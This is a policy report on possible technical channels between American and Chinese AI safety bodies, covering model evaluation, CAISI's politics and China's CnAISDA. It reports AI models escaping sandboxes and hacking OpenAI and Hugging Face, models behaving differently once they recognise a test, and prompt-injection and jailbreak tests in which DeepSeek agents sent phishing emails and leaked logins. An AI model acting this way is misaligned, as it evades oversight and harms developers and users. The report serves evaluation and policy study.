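# Technical Channels Between American and Chinese AI Safety Institutions

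## What would a technical channel between the two countries be?

A technical channel would be a standing link through which American and Chinese specialists exchange test methods, results or safety research. Companies in the two countries make the world's most powerful AI models, and these specialists work for the publicly backed body in each country that studies the dangers of such models. The channel would operate alongside a dialogue between officials and a line for urgent warnings, both of which the two governments agreed to in September 2026.

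### Frontier models and the bodies that test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) gives Anthropic's Mythos and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as the American and Chinese examples, and places China slightly behind. Because these models are general-purpose, one that repairs a company's software can also look for weaknesses in another company's, and a developer does not fully know beforehand what a new model will be able to do.

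A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, evaluators place it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it from reaching anything outside. They give it tools, a time limit and a copy of a network with known flaws, and record how far it gets. To test the safeguards, they ask the finished product for help with an attack, first plainly and then with tricks, and count the refusals. Behaviour is harder to test because evaluators are looking for things nobody asked the model to do.

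The resulting numbers depend heavily on the set-up. Suppose a model solves a task in one attempt out of five. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. One laboratory could honestly report 20 per cent and another 89 per cent for the same model on the same task.

Evaluators also face unsolved problems. At a Brookings Institution discussion covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment named two: models that may behave differently once they recognise a test, and sandboxes that fail to contain models. The second problem had already affected both countries. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of its training environment in July 2026 and hacked both OpenAI and the model platform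 Hugging Face, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was among the models that later acted outside the intended bounds of safety tests.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes frontier AI as the first technology of such importance that no government developed or incubated. A government that wanted to know whether a new model was dangerous therefore had to rely largely on the company selling it. AI safety institutes, publicly backed bodies that study and test the risks of advanced AI, were meant to let governments judge for themselves. Britain and the United States launched the first two in November 2023, around the time of the summit at Bletchley Park in England. China attended the summit and signed its declaration, which promised support for an inclusive international network of safety research. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*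 (2025) recounts that China was not among the ten members of a network of such institutes that first met in San Francisco a year later. Individual Chinese experts did join some of the sessions.

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the standards agency NIST. It tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers and cannot block a release.

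The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), introduced in February 2025, is a network of existing institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the safety institutes, though DigiChina found no clear indication at the time that it was a formal government office.

### Who is in the room

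Diplomats classify international talks by the official status of the people who attend. Track I talks are between government officials. In May 2024, for example, staff of the US National Security Council and the State Department met Chinese diplomats in Geneva to discuss AI. Track II talks include only private experts, such as professors, researchers at policy institutes and former officials, who can speak freely because they can't commit their governments to anything. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. The officials usually attend in a personal capacity, so that they can hear an idea without their government having to accept or refuse it.

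These labels describe who takes part in a meeting and leave the subject open. A Track II meeting between professors from the two countries could cover grand strategy or the details of a sandbox. A meeting between CAISI and CnAISDA would be hard to label. CAISI's staff work for the US government, while CnAISDA's members are universities and institutes, some of them under ministries and all subject to state supervision. The Americans would therefore attend as officials, but the Chinese participants might not.

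### Dialogue, alert line and technical link

| | Political dialogue | Incident channel | Technical channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Officials who can speak for their governments, with or without specialists | Designated contact points in each government | People who test models or do safety research |
| What passes through it | Positions, complaints, promises | Short notices of a serious event, and questions about it | Test methods, results, research |
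| How often | A few times a year at best | Rarely, but at any hour | Routinely, between meetings as well as at them |
| What it cannot do | Establish what a model is able to do | Prevent the event or prove its cause | Commit a government or halt a release |

The first two are easy to confuse because the governments announced them together. The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe a dialogue for sharing views on risks and benefits, and a separate communication channel for incidents. The Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) merged the two, making the incident mechanism appear to be the place to discuss risks and benefits. The headline's phrase "AI safety channel" could also suggest a link between safety researchers, which neither text mentions.

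An example distinguishes them more clearly than definitions do. Suppose an American company finishes a model that, in the company's tests, finds previously unknown flaws in common server software and writes working code to exploit them.

In a political dialogue, officials might take this up some weeks later. They could discuss what each government expects of a developer before such a model goes on sale, and perhaps promise each other that it will be tested first. They would need a summary of the danger but none of the code. Unless someone in the delegation knew how to test for the danger, they could not tell whether the summary was right or whether a Chinese model had reached the same level. Asia Society calls this the expertise-authority gap, meaning that the people who decide policy are not the people who can test models. The Geneva talks ended with the change of US administration, and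 Asia Society attributes this mainly to their being staffed by generalists. But this is a single case, and a new president might have dropped the talks whoever had staffed them.

Nothing would pass through the incident channel at this stage, because a dangerous ability in a laboratory is not yet an incident in the ordinary sense of the word. If the model escaped its sandbox during a test and entered the network of a hospital in Guangzhou, the American contact point would tell the Chinese one what had happened, which systems were affected and that no government had ordered it. The last item may be the most valuable. Christopher LaRoche warns that the other side could misread a technical event as an attack, according to a summary of his Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argument in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Sun Chenghao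 of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only acknowledge shared vulnerabilities for such a mechanism, not trust each other first. It also requires somebody to answer, and US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

The technical channel would have been in use before any of this happened. American testers could have explained how they measured the model's skill at attacks, including the kinds of task they set, the number of attempts they allowed and the tools they supplied. Chinese testers could then have applied the same method to the next Chinese model. After the escape, specialists on both sides could work out why the sandbox failed and how to build a better one. None of them could order the company to hold the model back, and a working group of researchers is a poor way to reach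 a foreign government in an emergency. But their work would not have to wait for a treaty. According to China Daily, Sheehan argues that technical exchanges could improve safety practice without immediately requiring binding restraints on either side.

### The rungs of a technical channel

The term "technical channel" covers both modest and ambitious arrangements. They can be ranked by how much each side has to reveal, from least to most: shared vocabulary, exchanged methods, parallel tests of the same public model, exchanged results, joint tests, and access to unreleased models.

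The United States and China would have to work to establish a shared vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", as DigiChina explains, and a CnAISDA member published a framework for AI security in 2018, before the present AI safety community took shape. A Chinese and an American specialist can agree to work on "AI safety" and have different problems in mind. The governments also use different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. For the cyberattack case, the work on this rung would be to settle whether a model gives "useful help" when it explains a known flaw, or only when it finds a new one and exploits it unaided. James Andrew Lewis,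 who has taken part in negotiations with China, argued at the Brookings event that standards, principles and guidelines were a more realistic subject than arms control, partly because the data for arms control do not exist. Much of what he recommends would begin on this rung.

In an exchange of methods, each side explains how it tests but keeps its findings to itself. Work within the United States shows that methods can be shared separately from findings. The National Nuclear Security Administration has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since 2024. According to Asia Society, the agency and Anthropic have also built classifiers, programs that sort dangerous requests from harmless ones, and are sharing the methodology with other developers. Sharing among American companies is much easier than sharing with Beijing.

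The most specific American statement also belongs on this rung. Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, in remarks carried by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Best practices are methods, which the two sides can exchange without inspecting each other's unreleased models. The exchange was also not an agreed programme, as EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list this area of work.

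Parallel tests need a model that both sides can already obtain, such as one whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Each body runs an agreed set of tasks on its own machines, and the two compare scores. If one gets 20 per cent and the other 89, they know the model is the same and can look for the cause in the number of attempts, the tools or the scoring. Neither has to disclose anything about its own country's secret systems, but each shows the other how good its testers are, and some security officials may object for that reason alone.

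A larger step is for each body to share the results of tests it ran for its own purposes. CAISI might report that a certain American model gives real help with attacks and that a certain safeguard failed to stop it. The recipient often cannot check such a report without access to the model, and the sender can leave out the worst findings. An accurate report also describes a weakness that someone could exploit. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes to begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public. This would avoid most of the risk but also convey less.

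In a joint test, the two bodies plan and run an evaluation together, using the same tasks and set-up. Specialists would learn from each other what written methods leave out, such as how to get a model to show its full ability. This exchange makes joint tests appealing, but it also makes them hard to accept for anyone worried about helping a rival.

Access to unreleased models is by far the most demanding form. It could mean sending questions to a model through a controlled interface or, at the extreme, holding a copy. Even a controlled interface would let the visitor collect the model's answers, which could be used for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, US agencies formally accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a malicious scale, and China rejected the charge. The US government gets early access only because developers consent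 to it. The executive order of June 2026 encourages them to provide up to 30 days for classified testing, and Asia Society describes even that voluntary process as contested. Companies therefore seem unlikely to give a Chinese institute the same access.

A channel could be useful without going this far. Methods for containing a model during a test would be worth exchanging even if the two countries shared nothing else.

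In September 2026 the two countries' leaders agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, and they discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), names no technical body for the dialogue or the incident channel, and neither does the Chinese account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). As of 6 December 2026, CAISI and CnAISDA have no publicly known standing link.

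## What can the American body do, and who decides for it?

CAISI could supply most of the American expertise for a technical channel. Asia Society believes it has more skill in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, and argues that any serious effort to engage China on such models will have to include it. But CAISI has little power of its own, and more senior officials decide whom its staff may meet. The White House became increasingly involved in running it during 2026.

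### From safety institute to standards centre

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NIST much of the work of writing test guidelines. Days later his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute as a new unit of NIST. In its May 2024 mission statement, the institute set three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good practice, and to support the institutions and communities working on the problem.

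The last of these goals extended abroad. The Commerce and State Departments hosted the San Francisco meeting of the international network in November 2024. The American and British institutes also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* describes this as the first joint evaluation by the two governments. So the American body has already run the kind of joint test that would be hardest to arrange with China, but its partner was a close ally and the company had agreed to the test.

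President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That June his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave the centre six tasks, three of which would have suited the old institute: writing guidelines and voluntary standards, testing models under agreements with their developers, and working with other federal agencies on test methods.

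The other half concern foreign countries, and here the two mission statements differ most. CAISI is to compare the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, track the adoption of foreign ones, and check adversaries' systems for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence". It is also to represent the United States internationally, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". Lutnick's list of bodies for CAISI to work with includes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, but no foreign safety institute.

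Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece republished by the Harvard Kennedy School, reads the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The tasks concerning other countries support this reading, but the testing changed less. NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI would stay inside the agency, and Lutnick kept cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as the main subjects of testing. His list does not mention loss of control, although the words "such as" leave room for it.

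The 2025 statement does not forbid meeting with Chinese testers. A CAISI official could justify a meeting as a way to promote American standards or learn about Chinese systems. But the official could not cite an instruction to cooperate, as a member of the old institute could have done with its partners abroad.

Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It made most of its agreements and published its evaluations under the name CAISI.

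### Voluntary agreements and a small budget

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, when CAISI was still the safety institute. CAISI can tell a developer what it found and recommend changes, but it does not license models, and a developer can release a model regardless of the findings.

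CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, can use export controls to restrict a model, and did so in June 2026. According to 张, in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the department used a little-known export-control directive to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, and lifted it at the end of the month once the company's security plans satisfied Lutnick. 张 adds that CAISI played no central part. Asia Society describes a narrower measure, which barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 because adversaries might trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. The episode suggests that a Chinese tester's contact at CAISI, however good, would not have influence over releases.

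CAISI is also small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Asia Society supports increasing CAISI's funding, noting that the models it evaluates cost billions of dollars to train, and OpenAI has also asked policymakers for an increase. A standing link with China would take time from the few specialists who test American models. The current budget might cover exchanging written methods, but regular joint tests would probably need extra money.

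One administration created the centre and another reshaped it, both without an act of Congress. Members of Congress have introduced bills to write it into law, but until one passes, a future Commerce Secretary could reshape it again. A Chinese partner would therefore have reason to ask how long any arrangement would last.

### Grading Chinese models

For *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in September 2025, CAISI staff tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The widest gaps were in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that one American model matched DeepSeek's best performance at an average of 35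 per cent lower cost.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. To test for hijacking, evaluators give an AI agent an ordinary job, such as handling somebody's email, hide a hostile instruction in the material it has to read, and count how often it drops the job and obeys. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, obeyed the hidden instruction 12 times as often as the American frontier models on average. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or handed over login details. In another test, evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

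CAISI also measured political content and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many claims that it classed as inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

These results are informative, but the headline numbers need careful reading. A ratio of 12 could mean 60 per cent against 5, or 6 per cent against 0.5, and a company deciding whether to use an agent would treat those cases very differently. Refusal rates also depend partly on how a model is supplied. A company that sells access to a model can add filters, while someone who downloads the weights has to add their own. A low refusal rate is a real weakness in the downloaded model, but it doesn't show how a carefully run service built on that model would behave.

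Whether a model repeats a government's account of Taiwan matters to many users, and the 2025 statement made measuring it part of CAISI's job. But the political test does not measure danger as the hijacking test does. By putting both tests in one report, CAISI made it easier for Chinese specialists to dismiss the technical findings as politics. Lutnick made it easier still when he presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

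CAISI later evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American models.

This work makes CAISI a useful counterpart. Its testers know several Chinese models well, and they did not need permission to study them because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights. In a parallel test, a Chinese laboratory could run the hijacking tasks on the same weights and see whether it also got a ratio near 12.

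Asia Society also recognises that the same work makes CAISI an awkward formal diplomatic counterpart, because it ties the centre to sometimes politicised assessments of Chinese companies. A Chinese institute that explained how it tests DeepSeek's models might see that explanation used in the next American report on DeepSeek's failings. The worry is reasonable, since CAISI is instructed to look for such failings and works alongside the export-control bureau. An agreement on how each side may use what it learns could reduce the problem, but would not remove it while evaluating Chinese models remains one of CAISI's main tasks.

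### The executive order of June 2026

CAISI's public evaluations cover many subjects and use unclassified methods. The government has since set up a separate process under different agencies for the most sensitive subject, cyberattacks.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. His administration had briefly considered licensing the most powerful models, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The administration settled on a voluntary review instead, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or permits.

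The review begins with a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The NSA protects classified networks and breaks into foreign ones, while CISA helps defend civilian networks. The three bodies also set the level of ability at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model has reached that level, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.

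A developer can ask for this decision while its model is still under development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. The public release can come later. The partners get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool. Earlier drafts set the government's access period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

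The agencies had to design the voluntary framework by 1 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. By late September, the German Marshall Fund described a review mechanism that was already in place and that it considered voluntary in name only. TechTarget also questions whether companies that sell to the government, or want to, would feel free to refuse. If companies do feel pressed to take part, American testers could see more unreleased models than the voluntary wording suggests, but that access would result from pressure by agencies other than CAISI.

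The order does not mention CAISI. The three lead bodies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, when they build the benchmark and design the framework. The NSA director must consult other offices about a particular model, but not Commerce. Yet Asia Society describes the benchmarking as done "in coordination with CAISI", and Reuters reported in October that CAISI had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. Most likely, CAISI helps with the testing but has no formal say in the result.

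| Body | What it brings | Place in the June order |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Unclassified testing and agreements with five developers | Not named; Commerce takes part through NIST |
| NSA | Classified cyber expertise | Joint lead; its director designates models |
| CISA | Defence of civilian networks | Joint lead; consulted on designations |
| Treasury | Economic authority and a secretary close to the president | Joint lead |
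| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordination of cyber policy from the White House | Consulted throughout |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Science advice and promotion of AI | Consulted through the president's science adviser |
| Energy Department | Classified nuclear and radiological testing | Not named |
| State Department | Diplomacy and arms control | Not named |

According to Asia Society, the Office of the National Cyber Director had tried to become the lead agency for frontier models and played a large part in drafting the order. Asia Society doubts that the office suits the role. The office works on network defence, but a dangerous model may also help with biological weapons or act against its operators' wishes, and the order covers neither risk. An American delegation that wanted to discuss biological risks or loss of control with China would have to draw on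 CAISI, the Energy Department or outside experts.

The order limits what CAISI staff could say about cyberattacks. If the threshold is secret, they cannot tell Chinese colleagues what it is or how close a given model comes to it. The order provides for sharing the assessments only with AI developers and researchers, "as appropriate". Developers' access agreements will include confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, in addition to any limits in export law. CAISI could still discuss how to build a sandbox or count attempts, because it can describe those methods without revealing anything about the classified tests.

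### Burns, Fall and the missing reports

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. In April the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, but the White House forced him out after four days. Asia Society attributes this to his time at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon and had been criticized by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who still had influence there. 张, citing the Washington Post, gives the same reason.

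The department then chose Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no stated reason. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. NIST (2026) had announced Raman's confirmation only about two weeks earlier; he was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University. In early November CAISI still had no permanent leader.

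Burns's removal matters for contact with Chinese institutes as well as for staffing. People who know how to test frontier models often learned to do it at the companies that build them. If work at one of those companies can end an appointment within days, the government has fewer people to choose from, and a Chinese institute cannot be sure that an American expert it meets will still be in the job a few months later.

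The centre's reports stopped at about the same time. In June administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its model evaluations while the agencies carried out the new order. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The pause was still in force on 8 November, when the Associated Press reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". If CAISI finished any evaluations of newer Chinese models in those months, the government did not release them.

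The pause gives Chinese participants in a technical channel less reason to fear an unflattering report from CAISI. But published evaluations were the easiest thing for the two sides to compare, because nobody had to authorise an exchange. If CAISI is not allowed to show its findings to the American public, it is very unlikely to get permission to show them to Chinese specialists.

Other signs over the summer pointed to a smaller role for CAISI. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. 张 reports, citing CNBC, that officials named many participating agencies, including Commerce and Homeland Security, but not CAISI. Around the same time Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-led standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body would take over much of the work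 the government founded CAISI to do, and China's technical counterpart would then be a private organisation.

### Who could send CAISI to a meeting

CAISI has a short chain of command on paper. It belongs to NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Raman or Lutnick could approve a meeting with Chinese specialists on test methods, as long as the law permitted what the Americans planned to share.

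In practice, they would be unlikely to do so without the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an account from the news site The Information that Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly. Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Cairncross was then the National Cyber Director. The invitation reportedly came about six months before October, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. The same account describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to both men. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

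Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had commented when Reuters published. The Associated Press later partly corroborated the story. Two former officials told it that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will let the White House alter or mute test findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

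Both could be right, and they would affect a channel in opposite ways. A CAISI that answered directly to the White House could get a decision on a Chinese invitation faster, and its visitors would know that its promises had some backing. But they would also have more reason to wonder whether political officials had reviewed a result before sharing it with them.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day that Trump had not explained what powers it would have. In late November Clayton was also due to take over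 the Office of the National Cyber Director temporarily, in addition to his existing duties, while the nominee for the post, Kirsten Davies, waits for Senate confirmation, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*.

If the reported arrangement for CAISI still holds, one of its two supervisors, Clayton, is temporarily the head of American intelligence. That would trouble a Chinese university laboratory thinking of explaining its test methods to CAISI, though it might also reassure American officials who worry about what CAISI's staff could give away. Clayton could presumably approve or block a meeting, but no public document sets out his authority over the centre.

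The Treasury has the best claim to bring CAISI into the talks. Trump gave Bessent the lead in the trade negotiations that led to the AI dialogue. Bessent's department also helps lead the work under the June order, and he sits on the new Force. He said he expected an exchange of testing practices before the Shenzhen summit, and testing is CAISI's daily work. But he has no direct authority over Commerce Department staff, and Asia Society expects his small team to struggle with the number of agencies that will want to take part.

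The State Department could also ask for CAISI's help. The department took part in the Geneva talks, and its arms-control bureau handles escalation and strategic stability. Asia Society considers that bureau the natural choice to handle the arms-control part of a dialogue, but suspects that arms control is the wrong model for talks about testing and releasing commercial products. The NSA has expertise but is an intelligence agency, and Asia Society does not see it as an obvious participant in the first rounds.

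That leaves CAISI as the most suitable source of testers for an American delegation. Bessent could borrow a few of them as advisers, if Lutnick and the White House agreed, without turning CAISI into a diplomatic body. As of 6 December 2026, no one in the administration had publicly given CAISI a part in the dialogue or the incident channel.

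## Who would be the counterpart in China?

No Chinese body matches CAISI. CnAISDA represents Chinese safety research abroad, but its member institutes do the testing, several ministries regulate the companies, and party leaders oversee the ministries. American testers could compare methods with a laboratory in Shanghai, but a promise about which models Chinese companies may release would have to come from officials who do not run tests.

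### How CnAISDA came about

China had no AI safety institute for more than a year after Britain and the United States launched theirs. However, a 2024 IAPS survey, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, identified several government-linked Chinese institutions doing similar work.

ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that in July 2024 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly urged China to set up an AI safety institute so that it could join the growing international network. Yao is perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, and Zhang is a former president of the technology company Baidu. That year, the Communist Party also called for "oversight systems" for AI safety in the decision of its Third Plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee. The call appeared in a passage about large-scale dangers such as natural disasters. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious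 About AI Safety?* recounts that many observers took it as a hint that China would soon have a domestic body to test frontier models.

China had no such body when the network met in San Francisco that November. DigiChina lists the explanations circulating at the time: bureaucratic friction in Beijing, organisers who preferred like-minded partners, or Chinese officials who feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. Which explanation was right remains unclear.

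CnAISDA was online by 6 February 2025, a few days before the AI Action Summit in Paris, and held its launch event alongside the summit. An official list of side events labelled CnAISDA "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute".

Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name uses "Association" instead of "Network" and puts safety before development. The network has no staff of its own, though someone who knew only the English name might expect it to, and might also expect safety to be its main business.

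### Members and leading figures

CnAISDA has eight members. Four are universities or research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) brings together much of the city's technical AI community. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trains its own models and tests other developers' models. The last two are think tanks with close ties to the state. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) is affiliated with the industry ministry, and CAICT, the telecoms academy, writes standards and evaluates AI systems.

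CnAISDA is centered at Tsinghua, where it has its official address and telephone number and where many of its leading figures work. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public spokesperson. Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, gives it scientific standing. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, advises China's cabinet, the State Council. CnAISDA's website also features Shanghai laboratory director Zhou Bowen, Wei Kai of CAICT, Xu Wei of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

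The government built a coalition and so avoided choosing among institutions that all had some claim to the role. AI Frontiers points out that Canada and France also adopted decentralised safety institutes, so this structure alone does not make CnAISDA unusual. But anyone dealing with CnAISDA has to find out which member they are dealing with.

### What the network has done

CnAISDA has mostly held meetings. In July 2025 it hosted several well-attended panels at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, where Chinese and foreign experts discussed how to verify agreements by technical means and what could go wrong when many AI agents interact.

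In December 2024, 17 large Chinese developers signed safety commitments organised by CAICT's AI Industry Alliance. These closely followed the pledges that companies from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. CnAISDA later presented a version in Shanghai under its own name. It put slightly more weight on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek, which had signed the original, was not among the signatories. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledges had fulfilled them, while compliance elsewhere was patchy. An American negotiator should therefore not treat a pledge collected by CnAISDA as evidence of what Chinese companies do.

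The meeting at WAIC the following year was closer to the work of a technical channel. CnAISDA held it behind closed doors on 18 July 2026. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) lists the main speakers and topics. Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation of frontier models. He grouped the risks into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", and argued that open methods and reproducible evaluations build trust. Xu Wei spoke about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety. Maturity models usually grade how well an organisation manages a problem, so this one would complement tests of the AI models themselves.

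More than 70 people attended, including members of the American, British, Dutch, Indian, Singaporean and South Korean delegations to the conference. They discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards. The published account does not mention any joint test or agreement, or whether any of the Americans worked for their government.

CnAISDA does not test models itself, but several of its members do, according to Asia Society, which expects that the dialogue with the United States could push China to concentrate testing in a smaller, more powerful group of these members. China has not publicly done so. For now, CnAISDA can pass on an invitation, but one of its members would have to supply the testers and computers.

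### The institutes that could do the testing

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the strongest candidate. It builds the InternLM family of models, so its engineers know from their own work how training choices change a model's behaviour and how a benchmark becomes useless once its questions leak into the training data. Its OpenCompass platform tests open and proprietary models on hundreds of benchmarks. Paul Triolo calls the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable Chinese institution for evaluating frontier systems in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

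In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out how a developer should monitor and manage severe risks. They also published results from tests of Chinese and foreign models based on the framework. Until then, Chinese evaluators had paid little attention to strategic deception, models that conduct research on their own, or CBRN weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the work had moved closer to American and British evaluations in the risks it covered and its methods.

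The Shanghai laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. Two teams that use the same software in a parallel test can compare their settings line by line. CAISI has tested Chinese models and the Shanghai laboratory has tested foreign ones, so each side already has results that the other could try to reproduce.

But the laboratory is in an awkward position to evaluate models. It receives government support, does commercial work and competes with the companies whose models it might judge. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can demand an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. CAISI cannot stop a release either, but it has agreements with developers for access to their models and sells none of its own.

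Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance works on broader questions. Its ForesightSafety Bench covers autonomous AI agents, AI in scientific research, robots, and catastrophic and existential risks. DigiChina dates the institute's launch to September 2024, while Asia Society says it was established in February 2025. The institute was not a member of CnAISDA, although Zeng is one of the network's leading figures. He has also served on the UN's advisory body on AI, and Asia Society suggests watching whether Beijing includes him in its delegation to the talks as a sign of how it will approach them.

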